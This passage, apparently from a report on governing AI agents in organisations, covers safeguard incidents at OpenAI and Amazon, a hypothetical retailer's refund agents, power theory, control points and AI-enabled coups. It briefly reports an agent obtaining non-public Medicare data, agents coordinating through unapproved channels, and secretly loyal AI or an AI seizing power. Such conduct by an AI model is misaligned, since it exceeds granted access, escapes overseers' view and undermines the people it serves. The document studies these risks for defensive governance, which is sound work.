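When OpenAI published this account on 20 July, it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier. This offers limited reassurance, because the company did not yet know that an OpenAI agent had obtained non-public data from the Medicare portal on 19 June. That agent may have used a different model, but the incident shows that an error can go undetected for more than a month when nobody has looked for it.

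OpenAI gives no figures for how much the pause and the safeguards disrupted its work. It couldn't use the model during the pause, and it says the first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative, so staff presumably faced some needless interruptions. The company has since adjusted the system to reduce them. Without counts of interruptions and of bad actions caught, outsiders can't tell whether the system strikes the right balance between the two.

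### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

The Amazon case is harder to use because the company denies the part that made it famous. In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including an outage of about six hours. On 10 March, the Financial Times reported on a briefing note for an engineering meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors, according to the version of the report carried by Ars Technica, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The newspaper's text, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, attributed to Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, a new rule that would require junior and mid-level engineers to have a more senior engineer sign off any AI-assisted change.

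Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It said only one of the incidents involved such a tool, and none involved code written by AI. In that one incident, Amazon said, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Amazon also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off.

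Other reports suggest that Amazon did tighten its controls on code changes. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites documents obtained by CNBC in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. She also relays the Financial Times' claim that someone deleted a reference to AI from the note before the meeting. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, under which engineers had to document changes and get two reviews before deploying them.

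If Amazon required review of every change to those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it, that would fit both the reports of extra checks and the company's denial of a rule about AI. It would not explain the sentence about junior engineers, which is still disputed. So it is wrong to cite Amazon as a company known to have imposed senior sign-off on AI-assisted code.

The one restriction Amazon itself confirms is mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which it introduced after a separate disruption at its cloud business in December 2025. GeekWire reports that Amazon blamed that disruption on a user's mistake in configuring access controls, not on the AI tool involved.

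The cost and effect of each of these rules are unclear. There seems to be no public count of Amazon's outages before and after the rules took effect. Even if outages fell, that would be weak evidence that the rules worked, because companies tend to tighten rules after an unusually bad week, and the following weeks would probably be better anyway. Amazon could get a clearer answer by applying a new restriction to half of its product categories first and comparing the two halves.

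The reported sign-off rule would also have had practical problems. Senior engineers are the scarcest reviewers, and at the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI had already doubled the load on each reviewer. A rule that applies only to AI-assisted work also gives a hurried engineer a reason not to mention the AI. If Amazon's account is right, a check on AI-written code would have missed the one incident that involved AI, because the error was in the advice, not the code. The remedies that fit that account are correcting the wiki and limiting how far one person's mistake can spread.

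By November, Amazon had changed its guidelines for software engineers to put results for customers ahead of how much AI the engineers use, according to *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026). The change may reduce the pressure to use AI for its own sake, but it doesn't show what the extra reviews achieved.

### Keeping the ability to take the work back

Every condition for narrowing the agents' authority assumes that people can take the work back. Lowering the threshold from €400 to €100 would return 200 reviews a day to the queue, which is ten hours' work at three minutes each. A retailer that moved its reviewers to another department when the trial succeeded would have nobody to do this work. Retailers should keep the reviewers' posts, or at least reserve their time, until the agents have held the wider authority through a busy season.

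Switching the agents off altogether is far harder. Suppose a clerk needs six minutes to decide a claim from scratch and the department has ten clerks left. They can decide 800 claims a day while another 3,200 pile up, so after three days 9,600 customers will be waiting.

The clerks may also have become slower and less accurate. Holmström argues that when agents do the first analysis, unwritten expertise fades and people let more pass before they escalate a case. IMDA warns that losing "tradecraft", the practical skill of doing the job, can threaten business continuity, and advises companies to maintain that skill through training. These warnings are plausible, but nobody knows how quickly the skill would fade in a refund department. New staff are a particular worry because those who have seen only exceptions haven't learned what an ordinary claim looks like.

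Fading skill also distorts the agents' record. If reviewers go from catching 50% of errors to catching 25%, the agents will appear to have improved. But 300 refunds with no errors found would then support only the claim that the error rate is below 4%, rather than below 2%. A manager who relied on this record would raise the threshold just as the staff became less able to notice the consequences.

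The retailer can guard against this by randomly selecting one claim in 50 for clerks to decide without seeing an agent's answer. That is 80 claims a day, which at six minutes each is one full-time job that the clerks can share by taking a day in turn. If the agents also record what they would have done, these claims add to the evidence about the agents. This work is easy to cut because its absence has no visible effect, so the mandate should list it among the conditions for the higher threshold.

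Practice maintains the clerks' skills, but the retailer would still be 40 clerks short in a long stoppage, so it needs to plan a reduced service in advance. Software with fixed rules could refund cheap items that the warehouse has scanned in, while the clerks handle the oldest claims and those involving injuries or large sums. The department should run this way for a day twice a year and record how many claims it clears and how many it gets wrong. If the backlog after that day is more than the company could tolerate for a week, the agents already have more work than the retailer can take back, and the manager should fix that before considering a higher threshold.

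## Finding power that the organisation chart does not show

A day without the agents may also reveal whom the department depends on. Suppose the clerks can't start work because only one engineer knows how to redirect the queue, and he is away. The organisation chart puts him three levels below the finance director and doesn't show that the whole department depends on him. Sociologists and economists studied positions like this long before companies had AI agents, and their work suggests where a manager should look for them.

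### The mechanics in the tobacco factories

The French sociologist Michel Crozier drew on his research in France's state tobacco monopoly for *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of a 1964 book. *Les ateliers du Monopole Industriel*, a French teaching case based on that research, describes the workshops. Each had 60 to 120 production workers (mostly women), about a dozen maintenance workers, and foremen who supervised production. Bitter labour disputes early in the century had led to strict rules that left the foremen little to decide. Seniority determined who worked at which machine, and fixed standards governed output and bonuses.

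The factory could not set a rule for when a broken machine would run again. Each maintenance worker had sole charge of three machines and answered to the factory's technical engineer. If a machine stopped for less than an hour and a half, its operators had to work harder afterwards to make up the lost output. If it stopped for longer, the factory could send them to duller, worse-paid work. The operators' work and pay therefore depended on how quickly one maintenance worker made a repair, and the foreman had no authority to hurry him.

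Only 33% of the production workers said the maintenance workers did what they could to repair machines quickly. But people were reluctant to criticise the maintenance workers they relied on. When asked about getting on well with them, 84% said they did so themselves, but only 52% said their colleagues did. The machine operators, who dealt with the maintenance workers directly, complained less about slow repairs than workers who had less contact with them. Only 17% of the foremen said the maintenance workers undermined their authority, and the rest gave answers such as "it depends" or declined to answer.

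A manager who asks staff whether they get on with the engineer will probably hear that they do. The manager would learn more by asking about the technical staff in general and noticing who avoids the question.

Crozier argues that people gain power when they control a source of uncertainty that affects others. Rules remove most of these sources and make the remaining ones more valuable. The more tightly an organisation regulates everyone else, the more independent its experts become. Crozier also describes a vicious circle in which resentment of the experts' privileges leads management to add rules and centralise decisions, the same measures that gave the experts their position.

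The same thing could easily happen at the retailer. Its mandate, approval table and escalation rules make most refunds predictable. If the agents start refusing valid claims, the engineer who can find out why controls one of the few uncertainties left. More rules for the clerks would not reduce the department's dependence on him.

The factories were unusual in that every group had complete job security and nobody could move between groups. Maintenance workers also led the two unions to which 75% of the production workers belonged, so some of their influence may have come from the unions rather than the machines. Crozier warns that his data are specifically French.

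### Being central and hard to replace

People can gain this kind of power without a skilled trade. In 1962 the sociologist David Mechanic attributed the power of secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates to their access to, and control over, people, information and "instrumentalities", which include equipment and money. Effort, interest, length of service, a central position and being hard to replace also matter. At the retailer, a clerk might volunteer to keep the list of suspected fraudsters because nobody else wants the job. Three years later, that clerk in effect decides which customers get their money without questions.

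*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) turned such observations into a theory about departments. In the theory, a department gains power from the combination of coping with uncertainty, being hard to replace and being central, which means that other departments' work depends on its own. The retailer's IT helpdesk copes with lost passwords, but an outside firm could take over next week. The only employee who understands customs law is hard to replace, but the refund department could manage for a month without her. The engineer who maintains the agents meets all three conditions.

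*Structural conditions of intraorganizational power* (Hinings, Hickson and colleagues, 1974) tested the theory on the departments of small breweries and packaging factories. In a short 1989 account, *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson explains that these companies suited the test because they all had the same easily understood departments. The team collected data by several methods, and Hickson describes the results as clear. But he was judging his own project, and small manufacturers with matching departments are a narrow sample.

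A later test gave weaker support. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found only partial support for a modified version of the theory. Clegg, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, argues that the theory is still open to an earlier criticism of similar models, that they neglect how people gain and use power. This is a reasonable worry in the retailer's case, where the division of work may explain the engineer's power, but the engineer may have chosen that division.

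All of this research is older than AI agents, so the idea that the people who configure agents will gain power as the mechanics did is an inference. Two of the recent studies are relevant but don't test it. Lee and colleagues interviewed nobody who had chosen the systems, and Park and colleagues watched developers supervise their own agents, which provides little evidence about influence over colleagues. A direct test would record whom managers consult about policy before and after a company adopts agents, and compare departments that adopt them at different times.

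But coding agents could make engineers easier to replace than Crozier's mechanics were. A newcomer can ask an agent to explain someone else's configuration, and may understand it in a day instead of a month. The agent would not help with a password that only one person has, or with a decision that nobody wrote down.

### When the person who approves does not decide

The person who has to approve important refunds can have little control over them, even if the approval step makes the manager feel safe. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

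In their model, a superior and a subordinate look for a project to carry out. There are at least three candidates, which all look alike at first. The superior learns what each would bring with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends the one he prefers and she approves it, because on average she gains from his choices and might do worse by choosing blindly. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore decides with probability

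e × (1 − E)

Suppose the superior has the right to decide in every case but is informed 20% of the time, while the subordinate is informed 95% of the time. The superior decides in 20% of cases, and the subordinate decides in 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%. In the remaining 4%, neither is informed and there is no project.

The organisation chart gives Mara and Jonas identical authority as reviewers, but Mara stopped 70% of the planted cases and Jonas stopped 15%. These rates give the retailer a rough estimate of E for each reviewer. If the agents are informed 95% of the time, they decide about 29% of the claims in Mara's queue and 81% of those in Jonas's.

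Parts of the model fit this situation well. Approving without looking can be rational in the model, as it can be for a reviewer who knows that 99% of the agents' proposals are right. Aghion and Tirole also find that a superior who oversees too many people, or has to decide quickly, loses real authority to her subordinates, as happens when the review queue is full. They consider a superior who can only reverse a decision afterwards, at a cost, and who therefore steps in only when the loss is large enough. A manager who has to ask a customer to return €40 will probably let the mistake stand.

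In other respects the 76% is too low for an approval screen. An informed superior in the model can choose any project, while a reviewer with two buttons can only accept or reject the one on the screen. The formula also treats the two parties' chances of being informed as independent. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary will share its mistakes, so the manager should count as informed only reviewers who have looked at the evidence itself.

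The model fits AI agents least well on motives. Its subordinate wants something for himself, such as easier work or a better career, and puts less effort into finding a good project if he expects his superior to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a superior can gain by interfering less. They even find that the best team size is always slightly too large to supervise properly, because an overloaded superior can believably promise not to interfere. A refund agent has no career, and there is no reason to think it will check delivery records less carefully because Mara refused its last three proposals. The retailer can therefore check its agents closely without the loss of initiative it might see in clerks.

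If the agents have no interests of their own, it also matters whose preferences their proposals reflect. An agent's proposals depend on its instructions, the information it can access and the model it runs on. When Jonas approves without looking, he gives up authority largely to the people who control those things. The support manager who told the agents to count from the order date decided dozens of claims without being named in any of them.

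Aghion and Tirole admit that real authority is hard to measure. They suggest using questionnaires, counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, looking at whom the decisions benefit, and finding out "who gets courted in the organization". Counts of overruled proposals can mislead, because people don't propose what they expect a superior to refuse. It is easier to see who gets courted. If the marketing team takes its plan for Christmas returns to the engineer before it asks the support manager, it has worked out that the engineer makes the decision.

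### Where the control points are

A control point is a technical position from which someone can change what the agents do, or stop them. A hybrid organisation usually has at least eight. This count is based on how such systems work, not on a survey of companies, so a manager may find more.

The agents' instructions are the most obvious source of hidden power. The support manager's line about order dates led to 63 refusals in three weeks. Articles and policies that the agents consult can have the same effect, so everyone who can edit them belongs on the list too, including wiki editors, whom few companies would think of as powerful. Amazon traced one of its incidents to advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated wiki.

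Credentials are the passwords and keys the agents use to log in to other systems. A person with a copy can do whatever the agents can do, and the log may attribute that person's actions to the agents. Approval settings contain the thresholds, the daily limits and the list of people who may approve. The automated approver's rules determine which claims no person sees.

Routing determines which reviewer gets each claim. Judging by the planted cases, Mara would let through about 30 of every 100 wrong claims, and Jonas about 85. Whoever adjusts the routing can therefore change how many wrong claims get through without handling any claims themselves.

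Control over tests and logs is a less visible kind of power. It determines what the company can find out, but using it doesn't immediately change any refunds. The person who chooses the past cases for a retest can make a weak model pass by leaving out claims supported only by a photo. Someone who cuts log retention from a year to 30 days makes it impossible to investigate anything older.

The supplier controls the model and the default settings, which apply unless the customer changes them. When Anthropic made automated approval the default in Claude Code, it changed how agents were supervised at many customer companies, although nobody there had edited any settings.

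Agents have also coordinated through channels that nobody had approved, as reported in August 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A list of official settings will not include these channels.

### Drawing the map

For each control point, the manager needs to know who can change it, who would notice if they did, who could replace them, and what would stop if they left. Job descriptions are a poor guide to this, and the system's list of accounts is a better one, provided it includes shared accounts and people who can grant themselves access. The manager should compare this list with a record of who actually made changes in the past six months. Whoever makes every change is probably the person others depend on, and unused access is a security risk.

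The best way to find out who would notice a change is to make a harmless one and see who does. The owner and the internal auditor should agree on each change beforehand and reverse it the same day, but shouldn't warn the people who are supposed to notice it.

| Control point | Where to look for people who can change it | A harmless test |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Edit rights on the instruction file and on every article the agents read | Change "Kind regards" to "Best wishes" in the agents' replies |
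| Credentials | The store where the company keeps its keys, and old scripts, messages and laptops that may contain copies | Use a key to read one test order from an unfamiliar computer |
| Approval settings | Administrators of the payment system, and anyone who can appoint them | Lower the threshold from €100 to €99 |
| Automated approver's rules | Edit rights on the rules and on the list of exceptions | Send all claims for one cheap product to a person |
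| Routing | The queue's settings, and supervisors who can move cases by hand | Give one reviewer ten of a colleague's claims |
| Test design | Anyone who can add, remove or relabel a test case | Remove one known failure, and restore it before the next real test |
| Logs | Accounts that can delete entries, shorten storage or switch off recording | Stop recording a single test order for an hour |
| Supplier's model and defaults | The contract, the supplier's notices of changes, and its staff with access | Ask which model version is running today, without letting anyone look it up |

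If nobody notices the new sign-off, that may only mean that nobody cares about sign-offs. The manager can learn more from a change that should trigger an automatic alert, such as the unfamiliar computer or the lower threshold. If no alert arrives, either the alert doesn't exist or it goes to someone who doesn't read it.

A manager can test whether a named deputy could replace someone by having the deputy do the job once, from the written documentation, while the usual person is on holiday. For example, a deputy for the approval settings might have to lower the threshold and then restore it. Asking deputies whether they could do the job is less reliable, since most people will say yes out of politeness. A deputy who has to phone the usual person four times during the test is not yet able to replace them.

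If an employee left, some work might stop because it relied on their accounts or their knowledge. Keys, scheduled tasks and supplier contracts are often in the name of the employee who set them up, and a login code may go to that person's own phone. The IT department can list everything that runs under the person's account, then suspend the account for an hour on a quiet morning to see what fails. To check for reliance on someone's knowledge, the manager can look through six months of faults and note who solved each one. If one person solved nine of the last ten, the company depends on that person, whatever access they have.

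The person at the centre of the map should help to draw it, because he may be the only one who remembers that an old script contains a copy of the payment key. But his account needs checking against the system's records, because he may have forgotten something or left it out on purpose.

### One engineer at the retailer

The retailer's map might look like this. Tomas is the engineer who set up the refund agents. He and all the answers are invented.

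| Control point | Who can change it | Who would notice | Who could replace them | What stops if they leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Support manager, Tomas | A customer who objects; last time it took three weeks | The deputy for the wording, nobody for the technical part | Corrections that need more than new wording |
| Payment credential | Tomas, who has a copy | Finance, from the next working day's bank report | A contractor, after about two weeks | Renewal of the keys, and then all the agents' refunds |
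| Approval settings | Tomas; duty supervisors can only lower the threshold | The support manager, if an alert arrives | The payment supplier's helpdesk, after two days | Any increase in a limit, for instance before Christmas |
| Automated approver's rules | Tomas | Staff, from the next planted cases | The same contractor | Updates against new kinds of fraud |
| Routing | Duty supervisors | Reviewers, the same day | Any other supervisor | Nothing |
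| Test design | Tomas and one refund specialist | Each might notice the other's changes | The specialist, for the cases but not the software | Retests, so the threshold can't rise |
| Logs | An administrator in the IT department | The internal auditor, within a week | A colleague, within a day | Nothing at first |
| Supplier's model and defaults | The supplier | Tomas, who reads the notices | Nobody reads them when he is away | If the supplier withdraws, every decision by the agents |

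Tomas can change five of the eight control points and is the only person who watches a sixth. He may never have sought this power. The company needed someone to connect the agents to the payment system quickly, and he was the one who knew how.

The combination of approval settings and the payment credential is the most dangerous. Under the company's rules, an increase in the threshold needs the support manager's signature, but the payment system will accept the change from Tomas without one. He could set the threshold at €400 and use the credential to send refunds of €399, which would then need no approval. With 4,000 such refunds a day, he could release

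4,000 × €399 = €1,596,000

This is more than 13 times the €120,000 that the agents normally pay out in a day. A map that lists only job titles would show a software engineer with no budget.

Tomas can also edit the mandate's daily limit of €150,000, which should stop the payments after 375 refunds, and the lower limits on the total for each order, customer and refund reason. All of these are approval settings. The €1.6 million is therefore a maximum that assumes he has raised every limit, enough customers have orders of this size, and the account holds enough money. If he could edit only the threshold, the daily limit would limit the loss to about a tenth of that.

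The loss also depends on how long the change goes unnoticed. The payment system should alert the support manager when the threshold changes, but Tomas also administers the alerts. Finance reads the bank report each working morning. If the refunds begin on a Tuesday, Finance will see them on Wednesday, after about €1.6 million has gone. If they begin early on a Friday and nobody looks until Monday, the total could reach €4.8 million.

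The danger comes from Tomas's position and would be the same with a more trustworthy engineer. The map doesn't imply that he is dishonest. If the credential can pay only the card used for the original order, most of the money would go to customers, and he would need another step to steal it. Harm is more likely to come from Tomas typing a test value into the live system, or from a thief taking his laptop and gaining all his access.

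Tomas's everyday influence may matter more than the €1.6 million. Suppose the support manager wants the agents to accept a short video as proof of damage, and Tomas says the change would take two months. The manager has no way to tell whether this is true or Tomas dislikes the idea. If the manager stops asking for changes that Tomas is likely to resist, Tomas has begun to make returns policy. No log will record this, and Tomas may not be aware of it.

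He could also stop the agents by leaving without renewing their login keys, which expire on 31 January 2027. If Tomas resigns in mid-January, the contractor will have barely enough time to learn the system before then. If the contractor needs another week, the clerks will face a backlog that grows by 3,200 claims a day. This would give Tomas strong leverage in a pay negotiation that month.

### When the control point belongs to a supplier

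The supplier's row is the only one that nobody at the retailer can change. A recent dispute over Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, including OpenAI, shows what a supplier can do. Shah and Kalia (2026) reported for Reuters that SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, in August 2026.

OpenAI announced on 28 August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. Their contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of control, meaning a sale of Cursor to a new owner. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract provided. OpenAI also decided not to give Cursor any new models before the cutoff.

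OpenAI's stated reason was that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It said Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. SpaceX now owns both companies. OpenAI also sells Codex, a coding tool that competes with Cursor. IDC, a market-research firm, argued in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive weapon. Both explanations could be true, and the result for Cursor's customers would have been the same under either.

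Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that when the 12 November cut-off date arrived, OpenAI extended access without setting a new end date. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build on 30 November. Two days later, OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool and adds its most advanced ones. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the agreement includes stronger protections on how customers use the models and their output, but neither company disclosed the financial terms.

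The episode therefore shows that a supplier can threaten a cut-off and cause uncertainty, but it does not show how much damage an actual cut-off would do. A company whose developers relied on OpenAI's models in Cursor had to plan for a November deadline, then for no deadline, before learning in December that nothing would stop. The company had not signed the contract between OpenAI and Cursor or the sale to SpaceX, and a list of its suppliers might not have included OpenAI.

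The retailer could be in the same position if it buys its refund agents from a vendor that rents another company's model. The manager should ask the vendor which companies supply its models, how much notice they must give before cancelling, and whether they can cancel if someone buys the vendor. IDC noted that developers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts. A direct account with the model's supplier would protect the retailer if its vendor and that supplier fell out, but not if the supplier decided to cut off the retailer. The account would also create another credential for someone like Tomas to hold.

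The manager can then compare the notice period with the time needed to test a replacement. The trial for the €400 threshold took two weeks and the limited release another four, or 42 days in all. With 76 days' notice, the retailer would have 34 days left to choose a new model and connect it. But building a new record of 3,000 checked refunds takes 75 days, so to finish it in time the retailer would need the replacement running by the day after the notice arrived.

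OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic reports unconfirmed guesses from the technology site TechCrunch. OpenAI may have been unwilling to lose revenue from such a popular tool before going public, and SpaceX may have wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product that had just cost it $60 billion. If that is right, each company found the other hard to replace. A model supplier can easily replace a retailer with 4,000 refund requests a day, so the retailer should expect only the notice in its contract.

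## Limiting hidden power

A retailer can make sure that nobody changes what its agents do unless a second person agrees, or at least notices, even though it can't stop its model supplier from leaving or run the agents without someone like Tomas. Accountants and security engineers worked out most of the ways to do this for cheques and passwords. IMDA recommends several of them for agents, but its guidance is advisory and doesn't measure how much harm they prevent. The case for them therefore depends on how each one works and how it tends to fail.

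### Seven limits and how they wear out

Separation of duties is the rule that no single person can both make and approve a consequential change. In an accounts department, the clerk who enters an invoice can't also release the payment. With agents, the person who writes an instruction shouldn't also be able to put it into use. The rule takes time from a second person, who has to understand the change. It stops working when the approver reports to the author, when two colleagues sign each other's changes as a favour, or when someone on holiday lends out a login.

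The software enforces a two-person change by holding the new setting until a second account confirms it, so Tomas could no longer raise the threshold alone. This delays the change by some hours. The second person can also start approving out of habit, as refund reviewers do, but there may be ten such changes a week instead of 200 claims a day, so the approver has time to read them. The internal auditor can occasionally plant a faulty change to see whether anyone stops it.

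Short-lived credentials limit the harm from a stolen or forgotten key. A key store gives the agents' software a new key every hour and the old one expires, so a copy on an old laptop soon becomes useless. If the store breaks down, the software can't get a new key and refunds stop. The protection usually starts to weaken when someone gives a year-long key to an old script that can't fetch a new one every hour. IMDA adds that an agent shouldn't be able to pass on its authority, and that there should be an explicit way to request more.

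Logs are useful against an insider only if the people whose actions they record can't edit them. In IMDA's payroll case study, Terminal 3 records every step its agent takes, including actions the system blocked, in a log that reveals tampering. Records of blocked actions may reveal an attempt before one succeeds. Such logs take up storage and contain customers' private messages, so the company has to restrict who reads them. An insider can still switch recording off or act through a system that keeps no log. A simple defence is to compare totals. If the bank reports 4,000 refunds and the log contains 3,600, the auditor can investigate the 400 missing from the log.

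Rotation means a deputy takes over a colleague's job for two weeks a year. Many banks require some employees to take a long holiday because certain frauds need daily attention to stay hidden. Rotation also keeps the deputy trained. Work slows down while the deputy is in charge, and the training becomes outdated when the system changes, so a deputy who last did the job before two major updates is no longer prepared to take over.

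Publishing the agents' instructions inside the company lets reviewers catch what the approver missed. If Mara had been able to read the line about order dates, she might have questioned it in the first week. But a leaked copy would help fraudsters, so the retailer should show everyone the rules a customer must meet and let only a few people see the signs of fraud. The page with the instructions should display the text the agents are using, because a copy that someone updates by hand will eventually be wrong.

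An exit plan for a supplier lists a substitute and the date the company last tested it. The plan won't work if the substitute rents the same underlying model as the current supplier. Running the substitute on a fixed set of cases every quarter takes an engineer a day or two. The company also needs its own copies of the instructions, test cases and logs. IMDA advises asking suppliers to disclose how their agents handle data, and these disclosures would also show the company what it has to get back before leaving.

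### Prompts and thresholds as signing limits

Few companies would let a clerk raise his own signing limit from €100 to €400. Raising the agents' threshold by the same amount has a larger effect, because it covers 200 requests a day. Adding a sentence to the instructions, such as "if the photo is unclear, accept the customer's description", can have the same effect without changing any number, and so can adding an exception to the automated approver's rules. All of these changes should require consent from people of the same rank, and the same kind of record, as a change in signing limits.

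IMDA advises companies to define which changes trigger a review and to sort them by type. A workable test is whether the change could alter who gets money, who decides, or who would find out about a mistake. A new message sign-off would do none of these, so it can be made without review. Storing logs for less time does need review, even though it affects no refund, because it could make mistakes harder to discover.

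Authors shouldn't classify their own changes. The support manager, for example, probably regarded the order-date line as a clarification. It is safer for the software to rerun old cases under the new text and show the approver which decisions differ. The rerun has to be large, because the line led to only 63 refusals among about 84,000 decisions in three weeks. A test on 300 old cases would have had only a 20% chance of including one of them, while rerunning a full week, or 28,000 cases, would have turned up about 21. Some other differences would appear by chance, since an agent doesn't always decide the same case the same way, but the approver could easily notice a group of 21 refusals of pre-ordered goods.

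Agents shouldn't make changes to permissions or security. IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that automates office work, lets an agent resolve about 60% of its internal IT requests without an engineer. The agent doesn't handle the 10% of requests that include changes to permissions and security.

The duty supervisor can still act alone to narrow the agents' authority, and the second person can look at the change the next day.

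### Tomas's new position

The redesign below leaves Tomas with the work he is good at. The retailer pays a contractor for two days a month to act as his deputy. (The arrangement and its figures are invented, like the retailer.)

| Control point | What Tomas keeps | What others now do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Writes and tests technical changes | The legal department confirms policy wording, and the contractor confirms technical changes |
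| Payment credential | A test key that can pay out €200 a day | The key store issues the agents an hourly key that nobody can read |
| Approval settings | Gives advice | The support manager requests a higher limit and the finance controller confirms it |
| Automated approver's rules | Proposes changes | A fraud analyst confirms them |
| Routing | Nothing, as before | Supervisors move claims, and the auditor gets a weekly list of the moves |
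| Test design | Runs the software | A refund specialist and the auditor choose the cases |
| Logs | Can read them | The auditor's system stores them, and alerts about payments go to Finance |
| Supplier's model and defaults | Reads the notices | The contractor gets them too, and the finance controller keeps the exit plan |

The next table starts from Tomas's old position and applies the two most important changes in turn. The last column assumes he starts early on a Friday and nobody looks until Monday.

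| What Tomas holds | Most he can release in a day | By Monday |
|---|---|---|
| The payment key and every limit | €1,596,000 | About €4.8 million |
| The payment key, but no power over the limits | €150,000 | Just under €450,000 |
| Only the test key | €200 | €600 |

In the second row, the mandate's total limit holds. Tomas would have to stay slightly below it each day, because refunds stop when they reach it.

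The last row holds only if the approvers read what they sign. If a bad instruction gets past the contractor, the agents could still pay out €150,000 in a day. To get back to €1.6 million, Tomas would need both the support manager and the finance controller to raise the limits, either as accomplices or by signing without looking. The IT administrator who runs the key store also has more power than before, so alerts about that account should go to the auditor. The retailer should repeat the calculation for everyone in the table and for the reviewers.

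If each change takes 20 minutes to check and there are ten a week, the new checks take up a little over three hours of other people's time each week, and the contractor charges a fee. In return, the support manager can ask the contractor whether accepting video evidence would really take two months. Tomas benefits too, because he can take a holiday, and if money goes missing, the records will show he couldn't have sent it.

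### Every approver is also a gatekeeper

The finance controller can now block the Christmas increase in the daily limit. She might do so for a good reason, or because the support manager embarrassed her in a meeting. Even if she never refuses anything, people who need her signature may start to do her favours. Adding an approver gives one more person a veto, which also needs limits.

The controller should have a deadline, say two working days for a higher limit, and give a reason that cites a rule or a risk. If she misses the deadline, the request moves to a second approver, and her silence still doesn't count as consent. If she refuses, the support manager can appeal to the finance director, who took no part in the decision. The director should see the original request and her reasons, then uphold or reverse the refusal in writing so that there is a record of how often she loses appeals.

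Refusals should also expire. Suppose someone in Finance rejects video evidence in March because nobody has tested it for fraud. By September the test may have been run, but staff will remember only that Finance said no. If the refusal lapses after six months, Finance has to find a current reason or let the request through. Entries on the list of suspected fraudsters should also expire, because the clerk who keeps it can shut a customer out for years over one odd claim. Each entry should end after a year unless there is new evidence, and the customer should be told how to contest it.

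Some misuse shows up only when many cases are compared. Suppose a reviewer refuses 18 of 150 claims (12%) from customers who write in a second language, and 51 of 850 (6%) from everyone else. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in 100, but it could still have a fair explanation. For example, the first group may have sent more claims with only a photo as proof. The auditor should compare claims of the same kind, then have another reviewer decide the refused ones again without seeing the customer's name or writing style. If the auditor checks 20 groups this way, one or two may look suspicious by chance, so it is worth waiting for a second month's figures unless the harm is serious.

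Requests inside the company are too few for statistics to help. Warehouse staff may ask for five changes a year, and if the controller refuses four of them, someone has to read her reasons.

### Leaders who no longer need their staff

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) takes the concern that a manager with agents no longer needs clerks to cooperate and applies it to whole countries. Its summary starts from the observation that even dictators rely on other people, such as military personnel and civil servants, who can refuse, resign or warn others.

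Second, AI may remove this dependence. Davidson and colleagues consider systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. If such systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need those people's consent.

Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves instead of to the law or the institution. A system could also be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve everyone, which would be hard to detect. And a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Davidson and colleagues think heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try to seize power, and they see this risk in established democracies too.

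The proposed remedies resemble the retailer's limits, but on a much larger scale. Developers should write rules that forbid their systems to help with a coup, and let independent groups test whether the systems obey. They should inspect models, training data and training code for hidden loyalties, and secure their systems even against their own executives. Several independent parties should have access to the strongest capabilities. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person controls enough of it to seize power.

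The argument applies only if AI becomes far more capable than a refund agent and institutions hand over their most sensitive work to it. The old check may also have been weak, since soldiers and officials have often obeyed unlawful orders. An AI system that refused such orders in every copy might be harder to win over than an army, but only if the leader couldn't retrain or replace it, so it still matters who controls training.

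A reader of *AI-enabled coups* commented that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check. An attempted coup could therefore make it very easy for an AI with its own aims to take power instead. This might deter a cautious leader, but a reckless one who went ahead would create the risk of an AI takeover as well as a human one.

Sharing powerful capabilities with more groups makes it harder for one of them to dominate, but it also gives more people the means to do harm. The inspections look easier to defend, because they are useful even to someone who thinks a coup is very unlikely. For instance, a company might want to know whether its purchasing agent quietly favours partners of the vendor that supplied it.

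### What AI companies have promised and done

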